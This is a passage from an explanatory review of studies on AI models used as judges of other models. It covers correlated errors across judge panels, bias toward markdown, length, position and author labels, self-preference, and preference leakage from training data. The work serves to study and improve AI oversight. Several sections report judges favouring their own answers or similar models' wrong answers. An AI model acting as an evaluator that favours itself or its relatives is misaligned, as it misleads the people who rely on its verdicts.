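This kind of judge passes a wrong answer when it makes the same mistake, and fails a right answer when its own answer is wrong. Suppose the judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. A weaker model gets 70 of those 80 right and everything else wrong. A stronger model gets all 80 right, plus 10 of the 20 that the judge misses. When a model and the judge are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, as on HELM.

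| | True score | Right answers the judge passes | Wrong answers the judge passes | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 70 | 70 | 12 | 82 |
| Stronger model | 90 | 80 | 6 | 86 |

The stronger model's lead shrinks from 20 points to four. The order is still right, but if the weaker model shared 18 of the judge's 20 wrong answers instead of 12, it would score 88 and rank first. A copy of the judge would score 100, so no model could rank above it, however accurate.

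Most AI judges read an answer without comparing it with their own, and they may recognise a right answer that they could not have produced. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested nine such judges in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. The judges marked 39 models' written answers to up to 8,707 hard questions as right or wrong, without seeing the correct answers. All the models also answered the same questions in multiple-choice form, and the team used the results to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge.

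Their similarity measure, CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement), has the same form as Cohen's kappa:

CAPA = (*c<sub>obs</sub>* − *c<sub>exp</sub>*) / (1 − *c<sub>exp</sub>*).

Here *c<sub>obs</sub>* is how often the two models choose the same option. If the models report a probability for every option, it is the chance that they would match if each picked at random according to its own probabilities. The expected agreement *c<sub>exp</sub>* is that of two unrelated models with the same accuracies. With *k* options per question, and *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> as the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option,

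*c<sub>exp</sub>* = *p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>) / (*k* − 1).

For two models that are right 70 percent of the time on four-option questions, the agreement expected by chance is 0.49 + 0.09/3, or 0.52. If they actually agree on 76 percent of questions, CAPA is 0.24/0.48, or 0.5. Unlike the measure in the leaderboard study, CAPA rises both when two models fail on the same questions and when they give the same wrong answers.

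All nine judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them. After controlling for the models' accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was still 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. In one case, Qwen2.5-72B ranked a less accurate model above a more accurate one. It passed 71 percent of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, but on the multiple-choice version Qwen2.5-7B was right 41 percent of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51 percent.

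Goel and colleagues note that this is a correlation. To prove that similarity causes a judge to favour a model, they would have to make the model less similar to the judge without making it worse, and nobody knows how to do that. They also compared 130 models with others of about the same accuracy from different developers. Like the leaderboard study, they found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes.

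### Nine judges from seven families

Kohli measured how much such overlap weakens a panel. Nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, classified 1,000 pairs of sentences from the MNLI dataset by whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their majority choice served as the right answer.

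To predict how accurate a majority vote of independent judges would be, Kohli measured how often each judge mistook one label for another, separately for items on which the human annotators disagreed a little, moderately or a lot. Kohli then ran a simulation that drew each judge's vote independently, using that judge's own error rates. The simulated majority was right about 94 percent of the time.

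The judges' actual majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single judge, Qwen3-32B. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the effective number of independent judges was only 2.18 (95 percent interval, 2.07 to 2.31).

All nine judges were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The panel was unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 29 of those, or 9.1 percent, compared with about 0.02 percent predicted for independent votes. Unanimous verdicts were still more reliable than split ones, where the majority was right only 63 percent of the time.

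The judges also wrongly chose "contradiction" disproportionately often. It accounted for about half of the mistakes on the 51 items that every judge missed, but only 16.5 percent of the correct labels.

Using judges from different companies helped very little. Errors correlated at about 0.44 between judges from the same family and 0.39 between judges from different families. The three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different companies, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number to 1.93. Rewording the instructions, listing the labels in reverse or adding randomness left it between 2.15 and 2.17, and asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94.

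The human majority label is questionable for some of these items. Kohli drew a third of the sample from the items on which annotators disagreed most, and 36 of the 51 items that every judge missed came from that third. On 22 of the 51, fewer than half of the annotators had chosen the "correct" label. If a label is wrong, or is only one of two reasonable readings, nine good judges can all be marked wrong on the same item, which makes their errors look correlated.

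But disputed labels do not explain the whole result. On the 179 items where at least 80 percent of annotators agreed, the effective number was 2.67, still far below nine. Kohli repeated the test on RewardBench, a set of paired chatbot answers in which one answer in each pair is known to be better. The effective number there was 1.99, and the majority was right 92.7 percent of the time, compared with 99.5 percent predicted for independent votes.

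### Weighting the votes

If plain majority voting wastes information, weighting the judges better might recover it. Kohli tried three methods on MNLI, RewardBench and two more sets of sentence tasks, SNLI and AlphaNLI. Dawid and Skene's method estimates the judges' error rates from their votes alone. Accuracy weighting gives more weight to judges that did well on labelled items, and correlation weighting gives less weight to judges whose errors overlap with the others'. The last two methods need labels, so Kohli set the weights using four-fifths of the items and tested them on the rest.

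| Percentage right | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72.0 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Dawid and Skene | 70.7 | 77.6 | 89.5 | 92.7 |
| Accuracy weighting | 72.2 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Correlation weighting | 72.4 | 78.4 | 86.2 | 94.1 |
| Best single judge | 71.8 | 84.2 | 91.2 | 95.5 |
| Predicted for independent votes | 94.0 | 91.7 | 96.3 | 99.5 |

The first two methods closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the majority vote and the prediction. Correlation weighting closed 21 percent of it on RewardBench but did worse than the majority vote on AlphaNLI.

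Kohli concludes that no weighting scheme can make up for correlated votes. That is a little too strong, because ignoring eight judges and following the ninth is also a weighting scheme. On SNLI it would have closed almost half of the gap. The difficulty is finding the right judge. Qwen3-32B was best on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI and RewardBench, and only the labels revealed this. (Picking the winner on the same items that measure its accuracy also flatters it slightly.)

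Someone with no labels would have to pick a judge at random. On MNLI, the nine judges were right 67.5 percent of the time on average and the panel was right 72.0 percent of the time, so using the panel would gain 4.5 points on average. This supports a weaker version of Verga and colleagues' case for panels, that they protect against picking a poor judge.

### A panel that beat all its members

A majority vote can beat the best single judge even when the effective number of judges is only about two. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) built a dataset at Amazon of 12,726 product descriptions, each paired with a claim such as "colour: silver". Seven models, each with three prompts, decided whether the text supported the claim, contradicted it or left it open. The errors of these 21 judges correlated at 0.36, for an effective number of about 2.6. The majority vote was right 95.0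 percent of the time, and no single judge did better.

The labels favoured the panel, though. A program had written the descriptions and labelled each one. Whenever the panel's majority agreed with the program, as it did on 89 percent of items, the team accepted the label without further checks. By definition, this made the majority right and any dissenting judge wrong on those items. An expert decided the labels for only the other 1,416 items. The team estimated from an audit that 2.37 percent of the accepted labels were wrong, and correcting for this lowers the majority's accuracy to about 93 percent.

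The audit is better evidence. An expert rechecked 400 of the accepted labels and overturned 12, but none of the 100 on which all 21 judges had agreed. With a sample of 100, the true error rate could still be around 3 percent, but that is well below the 9.1 percent that Kohli found. The tasks may explain the difference, because it is usually clear whether a product description states the colour, while careful readers can disagree about whether one sentence implies another. How far to trust a unanimous panel therefore depends on the task as well as the effective number.

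### Asking the same judge again

One model voting several times is a cheaper kind of panel. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested this on LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of answers chosen to mislead judges. They sampled each judge repeatedly with some randomness and measured how strongly the errors in its votes were correlated. The correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax judges. At a correlation of 0.95, five votes are worth 1.04 independent votes.

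The smallest Qwen3 judge was right 46.3 percent of the time with one vote, 47.5 percent with three and 48.2 percent with five. These figures are a weak test because the judge did worse than a coin flip, and five independent votes would have lowered its accuracy to about 43 percent.

A comparison of two formulas over all the repeated-vote panels is more convincing. One formula assumed independent votes. The other assumed that each question has its own probability of a right vote, and that votes on the same question are independent given that probability. These probabilities follow a beta distribution with parameters *ps* and (1 − *p*)*s*, where *p* is the judge's overall accuracy, *r* is the correlation between votes, and *s* = 1/*r* − 1. When *r* is close to 1, nearly every question has a probability close to 0 or 1, so the judge's votes on a question are almost all right or almost all wrong,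 and adding more changes very little.

On LLMBar, the formula for independent votes missed the panels' actual accuracy by a median of 7.8 points, while the formula corrected for correlation between votes missed by 0.8. On PandaLM, a broader set of paired answers, the misses were 9.3 and 0.4 points. The corrected formula had an advantage because Yang and colleagues estimated the correlation from the same votes, but the results do show that this one number accounts for nearly all of the panels' shortfall from the accuracy predicted for independent votes.

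These correlations are between one model's repeated votes, so they are higher than the 0.39 between different models. Yang and colleagues' panels of judges from different model families also fell short of the prediction for independent votes.

### Judges built in a different way

All the judges so far were language models that write text. A judge with another design might make different mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write nothing. It compared TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider with three language models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. All five judged 5,003 items from nine datasets with human labels. Seven of the datasets mostly used graded scales.

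The decision models were often about as accurate as the language models, which cost 16 to 357 times as much to run. But on all seven graded datasets, the judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels. On essays by language learners, for example, the judges in the comparison with Jev had an average weighted kappa of 0.38 with one another and 0.18 with the labels. Noise in the human labels or a shared tendency among the judges to mark low could produce this pattern.

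To look for shared mistakes more directly, Rao and Callison-Burch took the 12 errors Jev was most confident about in each graded dataset, 84 in all. Of the three language models' 252 verdicts on these items, 242 (96.0 percent) repeated Jev's wrong answer. Rao and Callison-Burch also calculated how often each language model gave that same wrong answer on other items with the same criterion and human label. At those rates, general harshness alone would have led 50.3 percent of the verdicts to repeat Jev's error. For Decider's most confident errors, 86.5 percent of the verdicts repeated the error, compared with 47.9 percent expected from harshness alone. Larger models from the same three companies repeated 94.8 percent of Jev's errors.

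The researchers chose these items because Jev, a decision model, was confidently wrong about them, so they show the overlap in errors at its worst. Across all of Jev's errors, the language models gave the same answer as Jev 19 to 34 points more often than expected on six of the graded datasets, and 9 points more often on the essays. Many of the labels were also open to dispute. Of Jev's 72 most confident errors on items that several people had rated, 62 were on items where the raters had disagreed.

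The overlap limits the gain from combining the two kinds of judge. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated a system that accepts a decision model's verdict when its confidence is high and otherwise asks a language model. With the cheaper language models, the system beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, even though its confidence thresholds were chosen on the test items. Pooling the judges' votes gave no reliable gain over the most accurate judge.

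A different design may not be enough if the training material overlaps. Decider was built on one of Alibaba's Qwen language models, and an OpenAI model from the same generation as GPT-5.6 Luna labelled some of its training data. TypeSafe has not disclosed Jev's training data. Rao and Callison-Burch also suggest that the human raters may have followed conventions that were missing from the judges' instructions, and their data cannot separate these causes.

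### The case that the questions are simply hard

Hard questions can produce correlated errors even when judges share no bias. If a test has equal numbers of easy and hard questions, and two judges are each right on 95 percent of the easy ones and 45 percent of the hard ones, their errors correlate at 0.30 overall even if they are independent within each group. Someone who saw that correlation and knew only that each judge is right 70 percent of the time would wrongly conclude that the judges share a bias.

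Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, raise this objection against both leaderboard studies. (Nikhil Garg is an author of one of those studies as well as of the objection.) They reanalysed data from HELM and Hugging Face with item response theory, a method from educational testing in which the chance that model *j* gets item *i* right is

Φ(*a<sub>i</sub>θ<sub>j</sub>* + *d<sub>i</sub>*).

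Here *θ<sub>j</sub>* is the model's ability, *d<sub>i</sub>* is higher for easier items, *a<sub>i</sub>* is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. The team subtracted the fitted probabilities from the actual results and checked whether the differences were still correlated between pairs of models.

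The correlations were strongly positive, as in the earlier studies, when all items were treated as equally difficult. Allowing difficulty to vary shrank them sharply on both leaderboards and made some slightly negative. On this evidence, much of what looked like shared reasoning could arise because unrelated models tend to get the same hard questions wrong.

The earlier studies don't fully answer this. Goel and colleagues found models only slightly more similar on harder questions, but they were asking a narrower question, why similarity rises with accuracy. Kohli allowed for difficulty and found that it explained 7 percent of the gap on MNLI, or 13.5 percent with a finer grouping of items. But Kohli measured difficulty by how much human annotators disagreed, and a question that people find easy can be hard for every language model. The expected figures in the decision-model study don't account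 for item difficulty.

### Difficulty learned from the models' own failures

Jo and colleagues point out that the reanalysis has its own weakness, the lack of an outside measure of difficulty. An item counts as difficult if many of the models get it wrong, but they may get it wrong because they share a bias. If every judge on a panel mistakes long wrong answers for correct ones, the method will label the items with those answers as difficult, and no excess correlation will remain.

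The problem is worse because the main analysis treated every answer option as a separate item. Each wrong option had its own difficulty, which depended on how many models chose it. A shared attraction to a particular wrong answer, which the leaderboard study was meant to measure, was therefore counted as a property of the question. The correlations also shrank when the team fitted one difficulty per question, so this choice doesn't fully explain the shrinkage.

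In a second experiment, Jo and colleagues fitted the method to OpenAI's models alone, which probably have much in common, and found almost no excess correlation. Correlation among the OpenAI models appeared as they added models from other companies. Likewise, 40 very similar programs trained to predict people's incomes looked independent on their own but correlated once the data included programs of other types. The method cannot distinguish a hard question from a weakness that similar models share unless the data includes models that succeed where the similar ones fail.

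Jo and colleagues also proved that a flexible enough description of the items can account for any correlation between the models' errors. The proof gives each item a hidden property that lists which models will get it wrong. Once that property is taken into account, no correlation remains. The size of the excess therefore always depends on what the analyst counts as difficulty, and they recommend basing that choice on theory and reporting results under several choices.

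On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the models clustered more by developer than by the subjects they were good at, so the team concludes that some shared behaviour is real. On the HELM leaderboard, which has a narrower range of models, the team could not tell whether it was.

Measuring difficulty from outside the panel avoids the circularity. In one test, Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items on which people disagreed about equally. This kept the effect of human difficulty and removed everything else that the judges shared. The average correlation between judges' errors fell from 0.39 to 0.06. In another test, Kohli drew ten human labels at random for each item and treated them as ten human judges. Because the draws were independent, only differences between items could make their errors correlate. The effective number of judges was 5.8, which implies a correlation of about 0.08. So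 human difficulty explains only a small part of the correlation between AI judges' errors. The rest may be difficulty peculiar to language models or shared bias, and these experiments can't separate the two.

### Whether the cause matters

Hard questions and a shared bias both make the judges' errors dependent, but the cause doesn't matter to someone deciding how far to trust a single verdict. The majority in Kohli's main test was right 72 percent of the time, whichever caused its errors.

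The cause matters a great deal for a ranking. Suppose a panel compares models A and B on 100 questions, and A's answer is better on 60 of them. Fifty comparisons are easy, and the panel gets them all right, choosing A 35 times and B 15 times. On the 50 hard ones, each model has the better answer 25 times.

| How the panel decides hard comparisons | Comparisons right | Wins for A | Wins for B |
|---|---|---|---|
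| By guessing | 75 | 60 | 40 |
| By picking the longer answer, which is always B's | 75 | 35 | 65 |

The guessing panel's wins are expected averages. Both panels are right on 75 comparisons, but the first ranks the models correctly and the second reverses their order, because all its errors favour B.

The two problems also need different remedies. If the judges lack the knowledge to decide hard cases, the user needs a more capable judge or a reference answer to show them. If they all favor longer answers, the user can shorten the answers, correct the scores or tell the judges to ignore length. Changing the length of the answers without changing their quality could show which problem the panel has, but a difficulty estimate fitted to the judges' own votes would not.

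## Experiments that change the presentation and leave quality alone

The most direct test of whether a judge favours long answers is to lengthen an answer without improving it and ask the judge again. Researchers also change the order of two answers, their formatting or the stated author. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), for example, labels unchanged answers as the work of a human, a language model, an expert or an unknown author. If the verdict changes, at least one of the two verdicts was wrong, even if the researcher doesn't know which answer is better. Repeating the test on many answers shows the direction of the bias. Agreement between judges can't show this, because shared bias can produce the same correlations as quality.

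### Formatting and length

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026, Transactions on Machine Learning Research) tested five judges released in 2024 and 2025. In 50 pairs of answers with the same content, one answer used markdown (headings, bullet points and bold type) and the other was plain prose. The judges saw each pair in both orders. In another 50 pairs, one answer was a padded version of the other, on average 2.8 times as long, with no new facts.

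The right verdict on all these pairs was a tie. A judge's bias score is the share of its verdicts for the markdown or longer answer minus the share for the other one, so 0 is neutral and 1 means the judge always chose the markdown or longer answer.

| Judge | Markdown over plain prose | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
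| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

All five judges favoured markdown overall, though GPT-4o preferred plain prose for coding and creative writing. The judges' length scores differ in sign. Claude's −0.12 is a net difference of six pairs out of 50, which could be chance, but it clearly differs from Llama's +0.44.

The judges that favoured padded answers could still tell a complete answer from a truncated one. On 25 more pairs, each containing a complete answer and the same text cut to about 40 percent of its length, all five judges chose the complete version at least 88 percent of the time.

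Markdown may make an answer easier to read, which would be a good reason to prefer it. To check this, Soumik and a volunteer each chose between the two versions in 30 pairs, with the markdown version placed first or second at random. They picked markdown 57 percent of the time, while four of the judges picked it 73 to 97 percent of the time on the same pairs. With so few human choices, the true human figure could be as high as 70 percent, which is close to Llama's 73 percent but far below Gemini 2.5 Pro's 97. The judges preferred markdown most strongly for mathematics and factual questions, where headings and lists may help, so part of the preference may be justified.

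### What a vote does to these biases

Suppose the five judges could not call ties, and each picked markdown as often as its score implies. Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick markdown 88 percent of the time and GPT-4o 55 percent. If their choices were otherwise independent, two judges would agree on 63 percent of the markdown pairs on average. Majority voting strengthens a bias that the judges share, so a majority of the five would pick markdown 92 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for the average judge.

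On the length pairs, two judges would agree 51 percent of the time, about as often as by chance, and the majority would pick the longer answer 67 percent of the time. Claude's and GPT-4o's scores go in the opposite direction from the other judges' scores and cancel part of the bias.

The two answers in each pair are equally good, so any agreement above 50 percent comes from bias. Someone who compared the two sets of verdicts without knowing this would trust the panel more on the markdown pairs, where its bias is worse.

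### The order of the answers

Soumik also showed each judge two identical answers and found almost no net preference for either position (at most 0.04). But Yang and colleagues found that swapping the order of the answers still changes many verdicts. On LLMBar, a set of pairs designed to mislead judges, the weakest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, changed 32.0 percent of its verdicts. The MiniMax judges changed 11.7 to 14.7 percent. MiniMax-M2.7 had the highest rate of the MiniMax judges, although it was the study's most accurate judge on another dataset, PandaLM.

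Both results can be true because a judge can change its verdicts without favouring either position overall. If it changes 14 verdicts in 100, favouring the first position in seven and the second in the other seven, its net position bias is zero. A judge can also easily call a tie between identical answers, whereas on LLMBar it must pick between two different texts.

Judges that changed their verdicts more often when the two answers were swapped were less accurate on LLMBar, with a correlation of −0.957 across the eight judges. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because one answer in each LLMBar pair is better, so a judge that changes its verdict must be wrong in one of the two orders. Such errors make up about 7 percent of MiniMax-M2.7's verdicts, averaged over both orders.

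Position bias distorts a ranking of models less than markdown bias does. If each model appears first in half of its comparisons, a preference for first place helps every model about equally. But a model that uses more markdown than its rivals benefits from markdown bias in every comparison.

### Instructions meant to remove bias

Soumik compared nine prompting and voting strategies, including the plain prompt. In one, the judge compares each pair in both orders, and the result is a tie if the verdicts differ. In others, the judge reasons step by step or scores the answers on a list of criteria before choosing. A combined strategy uses all three methods.

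The combined strategy raised Claude's agreement with human votes from 58.0 to 69.5 percent on 400 comparisons from MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues' question set. Agreement rose from 63.5 to 71.0 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 65.0 to 69.5 percent for Llama. It hardly changed for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o.

The same strategy lowered Llama's accuracy on LLMBar from 66.5 to 53.5 percent. A rule that produces more ties can raise accuracy on MT-Bench, where people called 24 percent of the pairs ties, but on LLMBar a tie is always wrong. Step-by-step reasoning without the swap raised Claude's accuracy on LLMBar from 74.0 to 87.0 percent.

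The combined strategy also moved Claude's length score from −0.12 to +0.14 and GPT-4o's from −0.04 to +0.28, so all five judges now favoured the longer answer. One possible reason is that the list of criteria includes completeness, which may reward length. Under the same assumptions as before, the majority would pick the longer answer 79 percent of the time instead of 67, and two judges would agree 55 percent of the time instead of 51. These shifts are uncertain with 50 pairs per judge, but they show how a strategy can improve individual judges and still make a panel's errors less likely to cancel.

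Reasoning step by step reduced the preference for markdown from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Converting all answers to the same format before judging would be more thorough, and Soumik recommends it for comparisons between models.

### The name on the answer

When only the stated author changes, quality can't explain a difference in marks, because the text is the same. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) had GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon mark 90 AI-written texts out of 10 for writing quality. The filename named an AI model, a person or nobody as the source. All three judges marked texts 0.11 to 0.13 points lower under an AI model's name than under a person's. Because the penalties are nearly equal, averaging the three judges' marks would leave a bias of about the same size.

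The direction of the effect varied more between judges in an earlier test on four documents that Popov had written. Claude scored them 0.12 points higher under an AI model's name than under Popov's first name or no name, while the other two judges scored them lower. The effect also depended heavily on the document. The Claude judge scored a book extract 0.56 points lower under Claude's name than under a rival's, but scored an exam answer 0.75 points higher. An average close to zero can therefore hide large errors on single texts.

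Labelling work as the judge's own can also change its score. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models each pick 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200, then rate one another's selections on a seven-point scale. Selections scored 0.43 points higher when labelled as the judge's own than when labelled as another language model's, regardless of who had made them. All ten judges showed a difference in this direction. In a follow-up with research proposals, labelling a proposal as the judge's own raised its novelty score but lowered its feasibility score.

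Labels can also decide a comparison between two answers. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) paired two summaries by the same language model and labelled one as the output of a traditional machine-learning system. Between 29 and 51 percent of verdicts, depending on the judge, moved in the direction the labels favoured, and almost none moved the other way.

Hiding the author's name removes all of these effects, but a judge may still favour the style of its own answers.

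### A judge's own answers

A judge that prefers its own answer may be right. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) ruled this out by using questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a rival's. They measured how strongly the judge still backed its own answer, then replaced that answer with one from another model that had also lost to the rival. If the judge backs the substitute just as strongly, it is judging badly for reasons unrelated to who wrote the answer.

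Across 37,448 comparisons, subtracting this baseline left only 10.4 percent of the apparent self-preference. Some judges still showed a substantial bias. On multiple-choice knowledge questions, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers a 62.0 percent chance of winning, 19.3 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. GPT-4 showed the opposite pattern when judging news summaries, favoring its own inferior summaries less than other models' inferior ones.

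Another approach is to find answers of equal quality. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 20 models answer 100 questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer out of 10, and the team treated answers within 0.25 points of each other as equal. Each model then judged its own answers against equal ones, in both orders. The team counted how often each model chose its own answer both times, and subtracted how often it chose a designated answer both times when two other models had written the answers.

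Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1 percent of pairs, compared with a baseline of 43.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in only 19.3 percent, compared with a baseline of 42.2 percent. Models that were better at telling good answers from bad were not reliably fairer to other models' answers.

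The baseline corrects for how often a judge changes its verdict. It can't remove a general preference for a style, although Yang and colleagues say it does. In the baseline, either answer in a pair by two other models can be the designated one, so a preference for long answers cancels out. A judge that prefers long answers and writes them would still appear to favour its own answers.

The definition of equal quality also depends on two AI judges, whose scores had a rank correlation of only 0.66. Three human experts sorted 1,000 deliberately difficult answers into groups of equal quality, and their groups matched the automatic classification for 79.8 percent of pairs. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) has a similar weakness, because it measures self-preference against the verdicts of three other models. If those models share the judge's preferences, the method counts those preferences as quality.

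Chae and colleagues had models select story ingredients rather than write text, which avoids the problem of style. Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. The average preference fell to 0.003 points after adjusting for how good each model's selections were and how strict each judge was, and excluding two judges that gave nearly everything the same marks. This is evidence that models don't favour their own *choices* when they can't see who made them, but we can infer little from it about whether they favour their own writing.

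In Popov's study, models wrote the texts and the filenames didn't identify the author. Gemini gave Google's texts 0.55 points more than expected and GPT gave OpenAI's 0.34 more, while Claude gave Anthropic's 0.28 less. Averaging the three judges' scores would raise Google's texts by 0.18 points and OpenAI's by 0.11, and lower Anthropic's by 0.09. These biases don't cancel as opposed length biases do, because they affect different texts.

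### Models trained on the judge's answers

A judge can also favour a model that was trained on its answers. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained copies of a small model, Mistral-7B, each on 30,000 answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3. The three larger models then judged these copies against one another.

The team's leakage score measures how much better each student does with its own teacher as judge than with the other student's teacher. For example, the score is 20 percent if each of two judges gives its own student 60 percent of the wins. Both judges see the same answers, so a difference in the students' quality can't produce the gap between the judges' verdicts.

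When GPT-4o and Gemini were the teachers and judges, the score averaged 23.6 percent over two benchmarks. It fell to 8.9 percent when the judges were other models from the same series as the teachers, and to 2.8 percent when they were more distant members of the same families. A panel that excludes the competing models can therefore still favour some of them because of their training data, which companies seldom disclose.

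The judges could not reliably recognise their students' answers, with accuracies of 30 to 53 percent on yes-or-no questions. A small text classifier trained to identify which of the three teachers a student had learned from was right 82.4 percent of the time, so the answers contained traces of the teacher. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style but keep their meaning, the GPT and Gemini score dropped from 17.5 to 9.0 percent in a test with a newer Gemini judge. Removing the formatting had almost as large an effect. These results suggest that the judges respond to a familiar style without identifying its source.

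GPT-4o and Llama, by contrast, had a leakage score of about zero with the Mistral students. They may have had no bias towards their own students, or they may have liked the same style in both. The score depends on differences between two judges, so it can't detect a preference they share.

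## Comparisons with human ratings and later outcomes

Most of the work people give AI judges has no answer key. Changing only an answer's length or label can reveal a bias, but it doesn't show how accurate the judge is overall. Researchers therefore usually compare AI judges' assessments with people's. A few have also compared the AI assessments with later outcomes, such as how much a class of pupils went on to learn.

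### Leaderboards that reproduce human votes

On the automatic leaderboards AlpacaEval (2023) and Arena-Hard (2024), every model answers the same prompts, and a strong AI judge compares its answers with those of a reference model. These leaderboards became popular because they were cheap and ranked models in nearly the same order as the human votes on Chatbot Arena. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) put the rank correlation at around 0.95 in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*.

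To see what this figure depends on, Gao and colleagues had 12 AI judges each rank 18 models on both sets of prompts. These are the Spearman correlations with the Chatbot Arena ranking for six of the judges:

| Judge | AlpacaEval prompts | Arena-Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.49 | 0.66 |
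| Llama 2 7B | −0.13 | 0.28 |

All 12 judges came closer to the human ranking on the Arena-Hard prompts, so a high correlation depends on the prompts as well as the judge. A judge with a high correlation can still misorder some models. GPT-4 Turbo's correlation of 0.94 corresponds to a Kendall's tau of 0.84, which means that it ordered about 12 of the 153 pairs of models differently from the human ranking.

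Such mistakes matter most when two models are close in quality. Gao and colleagues recalculated tau using only pairs whose Chatbot Arena ratings were within a chosen distance of each other. They left out pairs whose 95 percent intervals overlapped, so the human votes clearly separated every pair that remained. As they reduced the distance, almost every judge's agreement with the votes dropped sharply. For GPT-4o on the AlpacaEval prompts, tau fell by about 0.25 for pairs that differed by about 40 rating points, which means roughly one more pair in eight was in the wrong order. A 40-point lead means winning about 56 percent of votes, and a developer comparing two versions of the same model may be looking for a difference of that size.

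Gao and colleagues also found that the best judge of single answers is not always the best judge for ranking models. On one dataset, they ranked the judges by how often each matched human choices between two answers, and then by how closely each reproduced the ranking of models based on those same choices. The two rankings of judges differed substantially. One reason is that a judge's mistakes on single answers have little effect on its ranking of models unless they favour particular models.

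A high correlation with human votes shows that the judge and the voters respond to much the same things. If voters are biased toward long or neatly formatted answers, a judge with the same bias will match their votes better than a judge without it.

### How a pooled human label can flatter a judge

Researchers sometimes report that an AI judge agrees with people more than people agree with each other. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) shows that a judge can get this result without being better than a person.

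Researchers usually have several people rate each item and treat the median or average rating as the correct score. They then compare how closely the judge agrees with this pooled score to how closely the people agree with one another. This comparison unfairly favors the judge because pooling removes much of the noise from the score the judge has to match, while each person has to match other people's noisy ratings.

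For example, suppose quality varies between items with a variance of 1, and each person's ratings contain independent error that also has a variance of 1. Two people's ratings then correlate at 0.50. An AI judge that is exactly as good as one person correlates with the average of six people at 0.65, so it seems better than a person. Comparing each person with the average of the other five corrects this, because that correlation is also 0.65.

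Looking only at disputed items also favors the AI judge. Suppose three people rate a summary 2, 3 and 4, and the researchers class it as disputed because all three ratings differ. The people who gave 2 and 4 are each 1.5 points from the midpoint of the other two ratings, and the person who gave 3 matches it exactly, so the average miss is 1 point. An AI judge that picked 2, 3 or 4 at random would miss the same three midpoints by only 0.78 points on average. The judge has this advantage because the researchers chose the item for the disagreement among its human ratings, without considering the judge's score.

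### What fairer comparisons found

He and colleagues reanalysed three sets of human ratings from software engineering. One has 1,163 summaries of computer code, with three raters each. Another has 400 commit messages, the notes in which programmers record what they changed and why, with six raters each. In the third, nine students rated how readable 124 pieces of code were. For each set, the team took the AI judge that had done best in the original study. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

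| What the raters assessed | Judge with the human median | People with one another | Held-out person with the others' median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java summaries: content | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Python summaries: content | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Commit messages: what changed | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Commit messages: why it changed | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Code readability | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.40 |

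In the usual comparison, the judge scores better than people on readability and on the reasons in commit messages, but it scores worse than a held-out person in every row. It also scores worse on the conciseness and fluency of the summaries, although the readability gap is small enough that it could be due to chance.

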